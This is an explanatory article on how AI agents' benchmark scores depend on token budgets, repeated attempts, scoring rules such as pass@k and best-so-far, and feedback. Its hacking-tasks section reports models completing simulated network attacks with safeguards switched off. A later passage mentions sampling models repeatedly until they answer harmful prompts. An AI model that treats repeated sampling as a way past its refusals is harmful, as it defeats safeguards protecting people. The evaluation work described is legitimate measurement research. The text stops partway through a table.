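# How AI agents' benchmark scores change with more attempts, more time, more agents and outside feedback

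## What is increased, and how the score is counted

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, a tool such as a command line or web browser carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses again. Developers and governments test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the work. The score depends on the model, but also on how long an agent may work, how many attempts it gets, how many agents share the task and what feedback they get on their results as they work. Two honest tests of the same model can therefore give very different scores.

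### Agents, runs and budgets

Engineers call the software around the model a scaffold. It gives the model its instructions, tools and memory, and contains the rules for when to stop. Anyone who tests "an agent" is testing the scaffold and the model together, according to Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. It produces a transcript, which records every message, tool call and result, and an outcome, which is the state of things at the end. What the agent says in the transcript may not match the outcome. In Anthropic's example, an agent may end by saying that a flight is booked, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

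Evaluators measure a run's computation in tokens, the word pieces that a language model reads and writes. A token budget is the largest number of tokens a run may use. Test-time compute is a wider term for all the computation used on a task after the model has been trained. Token totals grow quickly because a typical scaffold sends the model the record of the run again at every step. Reading a 100,000-token record a hundred times uses ten million tokens. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, allowed between 5 and 30 million tokens a run on the five main benchmarks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Engineering work can take far more tokens. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 4 to 18 hours for each of 26 tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding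 up a database. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, used an average of 211 million tokens a run, which cost about $105 at list prices.

### Four things an evaluator can increase

Serial scaling makes each run longer by raising the token budget or the time limit, which gives the agent room to explore, test its work and repair mistakes. Parallel scaling instead divides the same compute among several shorter, independent runs. AISI's *More compute, more capability* explains that the aim is for at least one of them to succeed.

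Several agents can also work on a task together as a multi-agent system. They divide the task, exchange messages or check one another's work, so an agent's result can depend on what the others did. Ten agents in such a system therefore differ from ten independent runs, even if both use the same number of tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues compared two extremes of feedback. In one condition, the agent received the reply "Your answer has been saved" after every submission, right or wrong. In the other, it received oracle feedback, a reliable signal from the evaluation of whether a submission is correct, and the run stopped at the first fully correct one. Tasks without a single right answer often come with a reward function, a program that gives each submission a numerical score the agent can try to raise.

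In practice these overlap. McFadyen and colleagues let an agent submit up to 999 times within a run. That counts as one long run, but with oracle feedback it can also work as a series of guesses, each marked immediately. Because of this risk, they removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, since an agent with repeated tries could guess the right option.

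Readers of published scores often cannot tell which of these settings applied. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources that reported results on the benchmarks they studied. Of these, 69% omitted the token budget, 56% omitted the number of runs per task, and 46% omitted the number of submissions per run.

### From runs to a score

A grader marks each run. It may be a program that executes the agent's code, another language model with a list of criteria, or a person. Some graders return pass or fail, and others return a number. Because a model's behaviour varies from run to run, evaluators usually repeat each task and need a rule for combining the marks into one score.

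The simplest way to score repeated attempts is to average them. AISI most often reports the fraction of attempts that succeeded, according to its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*. Its open-source testing software, Inspect, also averages by default, but the manual page, AISI's *Scoring Metrics*, lists other options: the median, the most common score, the maximum, the probability that at least one of several runs succeeds, and the probability that all of them do. Users can switch between these by changing a word or two in the settings.

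How the score is counted can change it substantially. Cole and colleagues ran each model eight times on each of 26 tasks and scored the runs on a scale where 0 is the starting solution and 100 is an estimate of the best attainable. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 54.6 when they averaged the eight runs and weighted the tasks equally, and 68.3 when they counted only its best run on each task. The agent's work is identical in both cases. The extra 13.7 points come from selecting the best run afterwards using the grader's results, which are based on test cases hidden from the agent.

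Four ways of counting matter most for what follows.

*Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k independent runs solves the task, so pass@1 is the ordinary success rate. An agent that succeeds in 75% of its runs has a 98% chance of at least one success in three runs, but only a 42% chance of succeeding all three times. Anthropic writes this stricter measure as pass^k. Pass@k is useful to someone who can check several candidate programs and keep one that works, while pass^k is useful to a customer who needs the agent to work every time. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) uses the gap between pass@1 and pass@k to measure solutions that the agent can produce but does not produce consistently.

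The *best-so-far score* is the highest score reached up to a given moment, whatever happens later.

The *final-submission score* is the mark for the last thing the agent hands in.

A *majority vote* collects the answers of several runs and takes the most common one. Strictly speaking, that is a plurality. AISI explains that when Inspect combines marks, its "mode" rule returns the most frequent value, while its "majority" rule requires more than half. A vote on answers needs an answer key only to mark the winning answer, not to choose it.

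### Scores that rise by construction

Suppose an agent hands in five submissions during a run, and they score 42, 55, 51, 60 and 48.

| Submission | Its own score | Best-so-far score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 42 |
| 2 | 55 | 55 |
| 3 | 51 | 55 |
| 4 | 60 | 60 |
| 5 | 48 | 60 |

The best-so-far score rises from 42 to 60 and stays there, while the final-submission score is 48. The best-so-far score would still be 60 if the fifth submission had scored 0. The order of the submissions doesn't affect the final best-so-far score either, so an agent that improves steadily (42, 48, 51, 55, 60) and one that gets steadily worse (60, 55, 51, 48, 42) both finish at 60.

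Pass@k behaves the same way, because one success is enough however many failures follow. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that pass@k and best-of-k, its counterpart for numerical scores, "both improve or remain unchanged as k increases". This holds as long as each added run gets its own full budget. If the evaluator divides one fixed budget among more runs, each run gets shorter and pass@k can drop. On the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, McFadyen and colleagues found three models that did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

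Unlike pass@k, a score based on a majority vote or a final submission can fall with more attempts. If the first attempt gives the correct answer, 17, and the next two both give 19, the majority vote is right after one attempt and wrong after three. Pass@k still counts the task as solved after three attempts because one of them was correct.

A plot of the best score so far can look like excellent progress even when the agent learns nothing. For example, if a program submits at random and its scores are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, its average submission always scores 50. But its expected best score after n submissions is 100 × n/(n + 1), which is 50 after one submission, 75 after three and 90 after nine.

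The same trap exists in real data. *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents five chances to adjust the settings of a machine-learning experiment, on 30 tasks, and scored only the last result. On its scale, 0 matches the starting settings and 1 matches a published reference result. Random search, which picks settings blindly, scored −0.034, slightly worse than the starting settings, though it beat them on 48.9% of tasks. If the score had instead been the best result so far, with the starting settings included, it could not have been negative on any task and would have been positive on at least that 48.9%, so the same random picks would have counted as an improvement.

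Huai and colleagues scored the most recent result rather than the best so far, so their curves could fall, and some did. Kimi-2.6's score dropped at the fourth attempt and then recovered. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 reached their highest average at the fifth and last attempt. That rise is better evidence of improvement than a best-so-far curve would be, because a best-so-far curve cannot fall even when later attempts are worse.

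The main curves of McFadyen and colleagues cannot fall, because they credit each run with its best submission so far. To measure the effect of this rule, the researchers rescored the runs that had no feedback, counting only the first or only the last submission. Success rates dropped on most benchmarks, and the drop was largest on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models reached a good answer and then moved away from it. Success rates did not change on SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark, because models that found a correct solution kept it. The counting rule therefore inflates scores a good deal on some benchmarks and hardly at all on others, and the rising curve doesn't show which.

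Some scoring schemes count the best-so-far value throughout the run as well as at the end. The benchmark in *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (2026) gives 70% of the weight to the average best-so-far value over the whole run and 30% to the final best value. If the five submissions above were already on its scale, the average would be 54.4, the final best 60 and the score 56.1. This scheme rewards an agent for reaching a good value early, which the final best value alone does not. A very poor last submission still does not lower the score.

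The leaderboard in *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026) goes further and stores a submission only if it beats the same agent's previous best. Any score history drawn from that database must rise, because it omits the submissions that failed to improve. The rule is still reasonable for this leaderboard. In its kissing number problem, for example, which asks for the largest number of equal spheres that can touch another of the same size, an arrangement that passes the check remains valid whatever the agent submits next. The best-so-far score fairly describes what an agent delivers if a reliable check is available at the time of use, but not if the check is an answer key that only the evaluator has, because users then couldn't use it to pick out the best attempt.

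### Reading a logarithmic axis

Charts of these gains usually put compute on a logarithmic axis, where equal steps to the right stand for equal multiples. One reason is that this makes the points easier to read. Cole and colleagues tested models at 1/128 of each task's time limit, then doubled the time allowed seven times to reach the full limit. On a linear time axis, the first four of those eight points would fall in the first sixteenth of the width.

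The other reason is that gains often follow multiples of compute more closely than they follow amounts. A straight line on such a chart has the form

score = a + b × log₁₀(compute),

so every tenfold increase in compute adds b points, and every doubling adds about 0.3 × b. Say an agent scores 40 with one million tokens and gains 10 points for each tenfold increase. It reaches 50 at ten million, 60 at a hundred million and 70 at a billion. At roughly 50 cents per million tokens, which is what the Claude Fable 5.2 runs on OWE-Bench work out to, those four scores cost $0.50, $5, $50 and $500 per run. The line looks steady, and the last ten points cost a hundred times as much as the first ten.

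Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) warns that a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic x-axis looks like healthy progress but represents exponentially rising cost. The philosopher Toby Ord found the same pattern in a plot of a reasoning model's performance on hard mathematics problems against the number of tokens it wrote. The Forethought essay's most vivid example is the high-compute version of OpenAI's o3 model, which cost about $3,000 per task on puzzles that an untrained person would do for $3. The essay estimates that the cost of a given result falls by about a factor of four a year, which would close a thousandfold gap in five years.

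Brute force also produces a nearly straight line. The Forethought essay describes an experiment that ran models up to thousands of times on each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. Between about 20% and 80% solved, the score rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts. Above that the curve had to flatten, because scores can't exceed 100%. A straight line therefore doesn't show whether an agent is thinking harder or only trying more often. A steeper line would be more informative, since it means that each multiple of compute raises the score by more than it did before. If the curve has only shifted left, the same scores take less compute by a constant factor.

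A curve may also still be rising where the test stops, in which case, as AISI argues, the reported score is a lower bound on what the model can do. Whether that inference holds depends on how the score is counted. A user with a larger budget can expect the same kind of gain if it comes from an agent finding and repairing its own mistakes, but if it comes from an answer key picking the best of many tries, the user needs an equally reliable way to pick. The question for longer runs, more runs, teams of agents and richer feedback is therefore how much of the measured gain is available without the answer key, and whether that part keeps growing or eventually stops.

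## Longer runs by a single agent

With a larger token budget, an agent can explore, test and repair more, and it can start again if its first approach was wrong. *MirrorCode*, a software benchmark that the research group Epoch AI built with the evaluation organisation METR, allows all of this. An agent has to rebuild a command-line program without seeing its source code. It can run the original program on any input and read the output to learn what the program does. It then writes its own version and calls a tool that checks the code against a set of visible tests. Calling the tool doesn't end the run, so the agent can fix the failures and test again until the budget runs out.

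A long run soon produces more text than fits in the model's context window, the largest number of tokens it can take in at one step. McFadyen and colleagues used budgets of many millions of tokens, but the smallest context window among the models they tested was 200,000. Scaffolds handle this with context compaction: when the record of the run grows too long, the model summarizes the earlier steps, and the scaffold then sends the summary in their place. McFadyen and colleagues set compaction to start at 130,000 tokens. Files that the agent has saved remain available after compaction, but a detail that appeared only in the old steps is lost unless the summary includes it.

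### What larger budgets added on five benchmarks

McFadyen and colleagues' main experiment tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 from OpenAI. All six used the same simple scaffold. The agents had a command line and Python for TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierMath. They had no tools for Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, so they could only think and submit answers. Each model made ten runs at each task, five with oracle feedback and five without. A run ended when the agent ran out of tokens, when oracle feedback confirmed a fully correct answer, or when a separate language model judged that at least three submissions in a row were equivalent.

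The researchers then worked out what budget published evaluations usually allow on each benchmark, and measured how much the score rose between that budget and their own higher limit. The table gives the average gain over the six models and both feedback conditions. The last column shows the gain per tenfold increase in budget, calculated by dividing each gain by the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the two budgets.

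| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
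| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench's very small gain came with a budget increase of only 37%. Its slope is close to FrontierMath's, although a slope estimated from so small an increase is rough. On HealthBench, the budget grew more than 600-fold and the score barely moved, so the extra tokens made almost no difference.

AISI's account of the same research reports a much larger gain for software, about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Published budgets range from about 932,000 to 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench and from 473,000 to 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro. McFadyen and colleagues measured their gains from the top of each range, while the 25% is measured from near the bottom. A TerminalBench score from a 1-million-token test is therefore likely to be far too low, while a score from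 a 7-million-token test is already close to what the model can reach with this scaffold at 10 million.

The FrontierMath gain is uncertain because it comes from only 12 tasks. Solving one more task in every run would add 8.3 points, so the reported gain of 11.7 ± 11.0 points amounts to about one and a half tasks. The researchers also warn that newer models may have been trained on some of the public problems. The gain was almost the same without feedback (11.4 points) as with it (11.9), so telling the agent when it was right made little difference.

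Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose by 15.5 points with oracle feedback and 8.3 points without it. Agents mostly used the budget to give a long series of short answers, and the score is based on the best one, so part of this gain comes from guessing more often.

A higher token limit also helps only if the agent reaches it, and most didn't. With oracle feedback, 31.0% of the runs on SWE-Bench Pro ended because the agent kept submitting the same wrong answer, and 0.3% ended because the tokens ran out. On FrontierMath the figures were 30.3% and 5.0%. They were closer together on TerminalBench, at 21.0% and 13.2%. A larger budget would therefore do little for SWE-Bench Pro in this scaffold.

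Both model families cover three generations, so the researchers could compare newer models with older ones on reach, reliability and efficiency. A task is within a model's reach if at least two of its runs solve it, so a single lucky success doesn't count. Reliability is the share of runs that succeed on tasks within reach, and a model is more efficient if its solutions take fewer output tokens. The analysis covered the five benchmarks above and a set of hacking tasks. Newer models had greater reach on all six, most clearly on FrontierMath and the hacking tasks. They were more reliable on every benchmark except HealthBench. They were more efficient on four of the six, with no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

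Newer models score higher mainly because they solve harder tasks and solve them more often. Tests with a small token budget can understate much of that progress, since hard tasks tend to need the most tokens. But AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

### Hacking tasks

The clearest gains from long runs are in cybersecurity. AISI worked with the security company Irregular on *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026. Each organisation ran models from November 2025 and earlier on some of its own private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns.

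Until then, evaluators had little reason to pay for such long runs. Many models lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from errors and planned badly over long stretches, so larger budgets mostly raised costs without improving results. The newer models in the test kept improving at budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically set. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate on AISI's tasks by about the same number of points, and the models solved about 8% of the tasks only after using between 10 million and 50 million tokens. AISI later reported that the latest models scored even higher with budgets above 100 million tokens.

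These runs were cheap compared with skilled labour. They cost about $10 on average at the 50-million-token limit, and every run cost less than $60. Irregular suggests judging a budget by its cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high at very low budgets because almost no attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens only prolong runs in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake or reached a dead end. AISI and Irregular both found this fall and rise on their harder tasks.

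AISI notes that it had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely. It also cites results from METR suggesting that some software tasks don't show the same continued gains.

The agents in these tests learned whether they had succeeded. Someone attacking a real network can usually tell whether a break-in worked, so longer runs would also bring extra successes outside the tests.

AISI tests full network attacks, which take longer than single hacking tasks, on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, AISI estimates. No model that AISI tested completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a cap of 10 million would have made them all look incapable of a complete attack.

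AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range so far, as a better defended network with no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave them extra starting access. Some runs lasted for days. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

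| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |

The median times imply that if AISI had stopped every run after 15 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra would have succeeded in at most 6 of its 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in at most 5 of 11. Both models would have scored 50% or less instead of 100%. The newer model needed little more than a third of the older one's time, so the time a task requires can fall quickly from one model to the next.

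### Runs that last for days

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that many coding benchmarks cap spending at about $1–10 per task. MirrorCode has much higher budgets because its tasks are far larger. Its 25 target programs include language interpreters, compression tools and software for biologists.

One MirrorCode task is to rebuild gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks to do this. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. A $10 limit would have stopped that run after 4% of its spending. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed one on a rarely used command. MirrorCode counts a task as solved only if every test passes, so even these versions count as failures.

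Another run, on one of the largest programs, lasted 19 days without human help and cost $2,600. Epoch AI's original experiments allowed 1 billion tokens per attempt, except on the largest programs. Its current leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens but only seven days, so a 19-day run would be cut short. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate, at 56%.

Agents get constant, reliable feedback during long runs on MirrorCode, because they can use the visible tests to see which parts of their program still fail. A customer who wanted an old program rebuilt could supply the same kind of tests. Epoch AI hides about a third of the tests until the final scoring, to stop agents from just storing the expected outputs. The target programs are open source, so a model may also have seen their code in training. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of memorisation, and failed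 on some that did. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation doesn't dominate the results, but can't rule out that it helps.

### Why the average rises so smoothly

The budgets that agents can put to use range from tens of thousands of tokens to billions. Much of that spread follows from the size of the tasks. AISI took 78 of its hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, found the cheapest successful run by any model on each, and compared its token count with the time a skilled human would need. The points follow a power law:

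tokens needed = c × (human time)^β, with β between about 0.7 and 1.0.

A task that takes a human twice as long needs twice as many tokens if β is 1, and about 1.6 times as many if β is 0.7. The data vary widely around the trend, and AISI has tested it only on hacking and software tasks.

AISI illustrates the relation with round numbers: thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These rise faster than the formula implies, since a thousandfold increase in tokens for a sixtyfold increase in time would require an exponent of about 1.7. The examples are best read as rough orders of magnitude, and the formula's exponent as the finding.

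The relation helps explain why benchmark scores rise steadily with the budget. If ten tasks take a human 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512 minutes, and an agent needs 20,000 tokens for each minute of human work, it can solve only the first task with 20,000 tokens and all ten with 10.24 million. Each doubling of the budget adds one task, or 10 points, so the average score is a straight line when the budget is plotted on a logarithmic axis. On any single task, however, the agent goes from certain failure to certain success at one budget. The straight line depends on the mix of task lengths that the benchmark's designers chose. If all ten tasks took an hour, the average would stay at zero until the budget reached 1.2 million tokens and then jump to 100%.

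Real agents need more tokens for the same task in some runs than in others. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve to each task, with the chance of success rising as the token budget grows. They found that the rise is steep, because the tokens needed for success vary little between runs on a logarithmic scale. If an agent instead made independent attempts at a hard task, each with the same small chance of success, it would need about 22 times as many attempts to raise the chance of at least one success from 10% to 90%. A steeper rise than that is evidence that the agent is building on its earlier steps, since independent attempts can't produce it.

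Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates using more compute to do better on the same task from using more because the task is larger. Hiring a human for a job twice as long costs twice as much, but this isn't a case of diminishing returns. The AI safety group expects language models to follow the same pattern up to some task length, which is greater for more capable models. Beyond that length, it expects performance to level off and each further improvement to take more and more compute. A rising benchmark curve combines both uses of compute. If a larger budget lets an agent finish a 20-hour task that a small budget had cut off, the extra compute is what a longer task normally requires. The returns are likely to be much worse if the extra compute goes to a one-hour task that the agent has already failed to solve in three hours.

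However, how long a task would take a person is a poor guide to how many tokens an agent will use on it. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared coding agents' token use with experts' ratings of how long each task would take a person. The rank correlation was only 0.32, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. 6.7% of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour, and 11.1% of the tasks rated at over an hour used fewer than the average task rated at under 15 minutes.

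Two differences probably explain much of the contrast with AISI's result. AISI used the successful run with the fewest tokens on each task, which leaves out the tokens that agents waste, while the coding study counted all the tokens agents used. AISI's tasks also cover a much wider range of lengths, and a trend that is obvious between a minute and a day can be hard to see between 15 minutes and an hour. An evaluator can use the time humans take to set the budget for a whole benchmark, but should leave a wide margin for individual tasks.

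### When longer runs make the answer worse

Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, reached a far less encouraging conclusion. The researchers, mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, combined 496 tasks from seven existing benchmarks into General AgentBench, which covers web search, coding, reasoning over long documents, and tool use such as customer service. An agent isn't told which kind of task it has, and it sees the tools for all of them at once. Under these conditions alone, most of the ten models lost about 10% to 30% of their usual score.

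The researchers then tested five of the ten on longer runs. They set several limits on the length of the record that the model reads at each step. The agent started the task afresh for each limit, and the scaffold prompted it to keep working whenever it tried to finish early. Accuracy usually rose at first and then levelled off, fluctuated or fell. For some models in some domains, it fluctuated or fell from the start.

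The model Qwen3-235B improved on search tasks as the token limit rose from 64,000 to 112,000, though each increase helped less than the one before. Raising the limit again to 128,000 brought no statistically significant gain.

Li and colleagues followed individual tasks and found that agents often solved a task at a small limit and failed it at a larger one. The researchers give two reasons. The growing record interferes with the model's reasoning, so it abandons a correct answer. Each limit also requires a new run, in which the agent may take a worse path. An agent with a 50% chance of solving a task at every limit will switch between success and failure from one limit to the next half the time. Chance can therefore explain why results on single tasks flip, but it is a weaker explanation for a fall in the average over many tasks, where lucky and unlucky runs should largely cancel out.

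The results look hard to reconcile with AISI's, but the two experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | McFadyen and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Opus 4, 4.5, 4.6; GPT-5, 5.2, 5.4 | DeepSeek-R1 and V3.2; Gemini 2.5 Flash; Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-Next |
| What the budget limits | All tokens read and written during the run | Length of the record at the next step |
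| Old steps | A summary replaces them at 130,000 tokens | The record keeps them |
| Larger budgets | The same run continues | A new run starts |
| What counts | The best submission so far | The answer at the end |
| Tools | Those for the task, or none | Those for every kind of task |

The counting rule explains why the curves from Li and colleagues can fall and those from McFadyen and colleagues can't. McFadyen and colleagues still give credit to an agent that finds the right answer and later abandons it, but Li and colleagues don't. The rule can't fully explain the difference between their results, though, because the overall pattern of gains from longer runs stayed the same when McFadyen and colleagues counted only the last submission.

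The budgets are also hard to compare directly, because General AgentBench limits the length of the record while AISI limits total tokens. General AgentBench's tool descriptions alone take up almost 64,000 tokens, so the smallest limit for Qwen3-235B left almost no room for work. The largest limit, 128,000 tokens, is just below the point where McFadyen and colleagues first replace old steps with a summary. If the record grows from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens in steps of 2,000, the model processes about 3 million tokens in total. AISI's budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens are much larger, and its runs kept the record short throughout.

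Li and colleagues tested a method close to compaction, in which two of the models summarised their progress before every turn on coding and tool-use tasks. In another version, the stronger GPT-5 checked the work and the agent revised it. GPT-5's checks raised the scores, most of all in coding, but under both methods accuracy still levelled off or fell as the runs grew longer.

The most likely remaining causes are differences in the models and the tasks. AISI and Irregular found that older models gained less from large budgets, and none of the five models in Li and colleagues' longer-run test appears in the study by McFadyen and colleagues. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are the only models that both groups tested, and General AgentBench ran them only on the standard test. The tasks also differ in how easily an agent can check its own work. An agent can try a password or run tests on its code,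 but when it searches the web for an obscure fact, it may have no way to tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one. Telling it to keep working may then lead it to replace a correct answer. AISI expects weaker gains where feedback is "absent, delayed, or noisy".

Spending more tokens on reasoning before a single action or answer can also make results worse. *Inverse scaling in test time compute*, a post by researchers from the Anthropic Fellows Program and other institutions, reports cases of this. It says that extra reasoning can reinforce bad habits of thought and that models need to get better at resisting irrelevant information. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* found a similar pattern in coding agents, whose accuracy did not rise steadily with the tokens they used. But an agent that is stuck uses more tokens because it is failing, so this finding doesn't show that the same agent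 would have done better with a smaller budget.

McFadyen and colleagues limited reasoning to 16,000 tokens per call to the model, regardless of the budget for the whole run. Accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam reportedly peaks at that level. The gains they found therefore come from agents taking more steps and making more submissions, and the results don't show what happens when a model thinks for longer before each step.

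## More independent attempts, and who picks the answer

An evaluator can also spend extra compute on separate runs that each start from scratch. A mistake in one run can't affect the others, and all the runs can happen at the same time. But they often produce different answers, so one has to be chosen. The score keeps rising with the number of runs if the evaluator uses the benchmark's answer key to choose, but it rises much less, and can even fall, if the agent or another model has to choose.

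### How the chance of one success grows

If an agent solves a task with probability p in each run, it fails a run with probability 1 − p. The chance that k independent runs all fail is (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

On a single task, the chance that at least one run succeeds approaches 100% quickly. At p = 0.5, the chance that ten runs all fail is less than one in a thousand, and even at p = 0.01, 69 runs give an even chance of a success. The average over a benchmark rises far more slowly. In this example, half of the tasks have p = 0.5 and the other half have p = 0.01.

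| Runs per task | Easier half solved | Harder half solved | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 1.0% | 25.5% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 9.6% | 54.7% |
| 100 | 100.0% | 63.4% | 81.7% |

Most of the gain from 1 run to 10 comes from the easier half. After that, the score on the easier half can barely rise, so nearly all further gain comes from the harder half. Real benchmarks contain tasks of many difficulties, so the average can keep rising over thousands of runs as gains on easier tasks level off and gains on harder ones begin.

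Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave models up to 10,000 attempts per problem. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of a set of programming-contest problems in one attempt and 7.1% in 10,000. The even smaller Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on mathematics problems. But no Pythia model solved any of the programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts.

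In one of their experiments, an agent using DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct resolved 15.9% of the software issues in SWE-bench Lite with one run per issue and 56% with 250, at a time when the best single-run score was 43%. Five runs per issue resolved 29.6% and cost $10.80 in total, while one run per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same scaffold resolved 26.7% and cost $51. The multi-run figures depend on using the benchmark's scoring tests to pick out the successful run.

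Measuring pass@k doesn't require a new experiment for every k. Brown and colleagues made N runs per task, counted the c successes, and worked out what share of all possible sets of k runs contain at least one success:

pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 3 successes in 10 runs, pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or 53.3%. Putting the measured success rate of 0.3 into the simpler formula gives 51%, and on average that shortcut comes out too low.

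On each problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially, but the curves, which average over many problems, improved only as a much slower power law. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) traced the slower improvement to a tail of very hard problems. They used the Pythia results on 128 mathematics problems and repeated attempts to get commercial models to answer 159 harmful prompts. The chance that every attempt fails fell exponentially for each individual problem and prompt.

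The simplest case shows how the two fit together. If the success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1),

so halving the failures takes about twice as many attempts. More generally, if the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), the unsolved share eventually falls in proportion to k^(−b). With b = 0.3, halving the failures takes ten times as many attempts. The one exception in the data fits the explanation. Llama 3 8B gave in to every harmful prompt within the budget, so it had no tail of hard cases, and its curve rose faster than a power law.

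A long, smooth pass@k curve therefore reflects the benchmark's mix of difficulties more than it reflects the agent, much as the mix of task lengths shapes the curve for longer runs. The curve's exponent can also be predicted by first estimating the distribution of p. In simulated data, Schaeffer and colleagues found that this method had roughly a tenth of the relative error of fitting a line to the curve.

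### When attempts get a score instead of a pass

An agent that designs an aircraft or speeds up a program gets a score with no natural pass mark, so pass@k doesn't apply. One alternative is to ask how often the best of many attempts beats the best of a few. Suppose one copy of an agent makes k_a independent attempts at a task, and another copy makes k_b. All k_a + k_b scores come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the highest. Leaving ties aside, the first copy wins with probability

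k_a / (k_a + k_b).

The best of ten attempts beats a single attempt 90.9% of the time, whatever the distribution of scores. The rate is the same for easy and hard tasks, so averaging over tasks doesn't change the shape of this curve the way it does for pass@k.

The same formula governs Elo ratings, which chess uses to turn win rates into a scale of strength. A player rated R_a beats one rated R_b with probability

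10^(R_a/400) / (10^(R_a/400) + 10^(R_b/400)).

The two expressions are equal if R = 400 × log₁₀(k) plus a constant. An agent's Elo therefore rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts, by 400 points for each tenfold increase and about 120 for each doubling.

This gives a baseline for agents that work continuously. If an agent's ten-hour result beats a separate one-hour result by the same agent more than 90.9% of the time, continuous work is doing better than ten one-hour restarts would. If it wins less often, restarting would have been the better use of the time, provided something could read the scores and keep the best attempt.

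Elo can keep rising long after the gains in score have become too small to matter. With random scores between 0 and 100, as in the earlier example, the best of 10 averages 90.9, the best of 100 averages 99.0 and the best of 1,000 averages 99.9. Each tenfold increase adds 400 Elo points, but the second raises the average score by less than one point. Elo also stops following the line once attempts start to reach the highest possible score, because they then tie.

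### One long run or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues reused the runs from their main experiment to compare one long run with several shorter ones on the same total budget. With 10 million tokens, for example, they compared one run of 10 million with ten runs cut off at 1 million each. They counted a task as solved if any run submitted a correct answer within its token limit. The table gives averages over the six models, and its last column shows the total budget at which ten short runs begin to do better than one long one.

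| Benchmark | Total budget (tokens) | One long run | Ten short runs | Gain (points) | Ten runs pull ahead at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | 28.3 | 23,000 |
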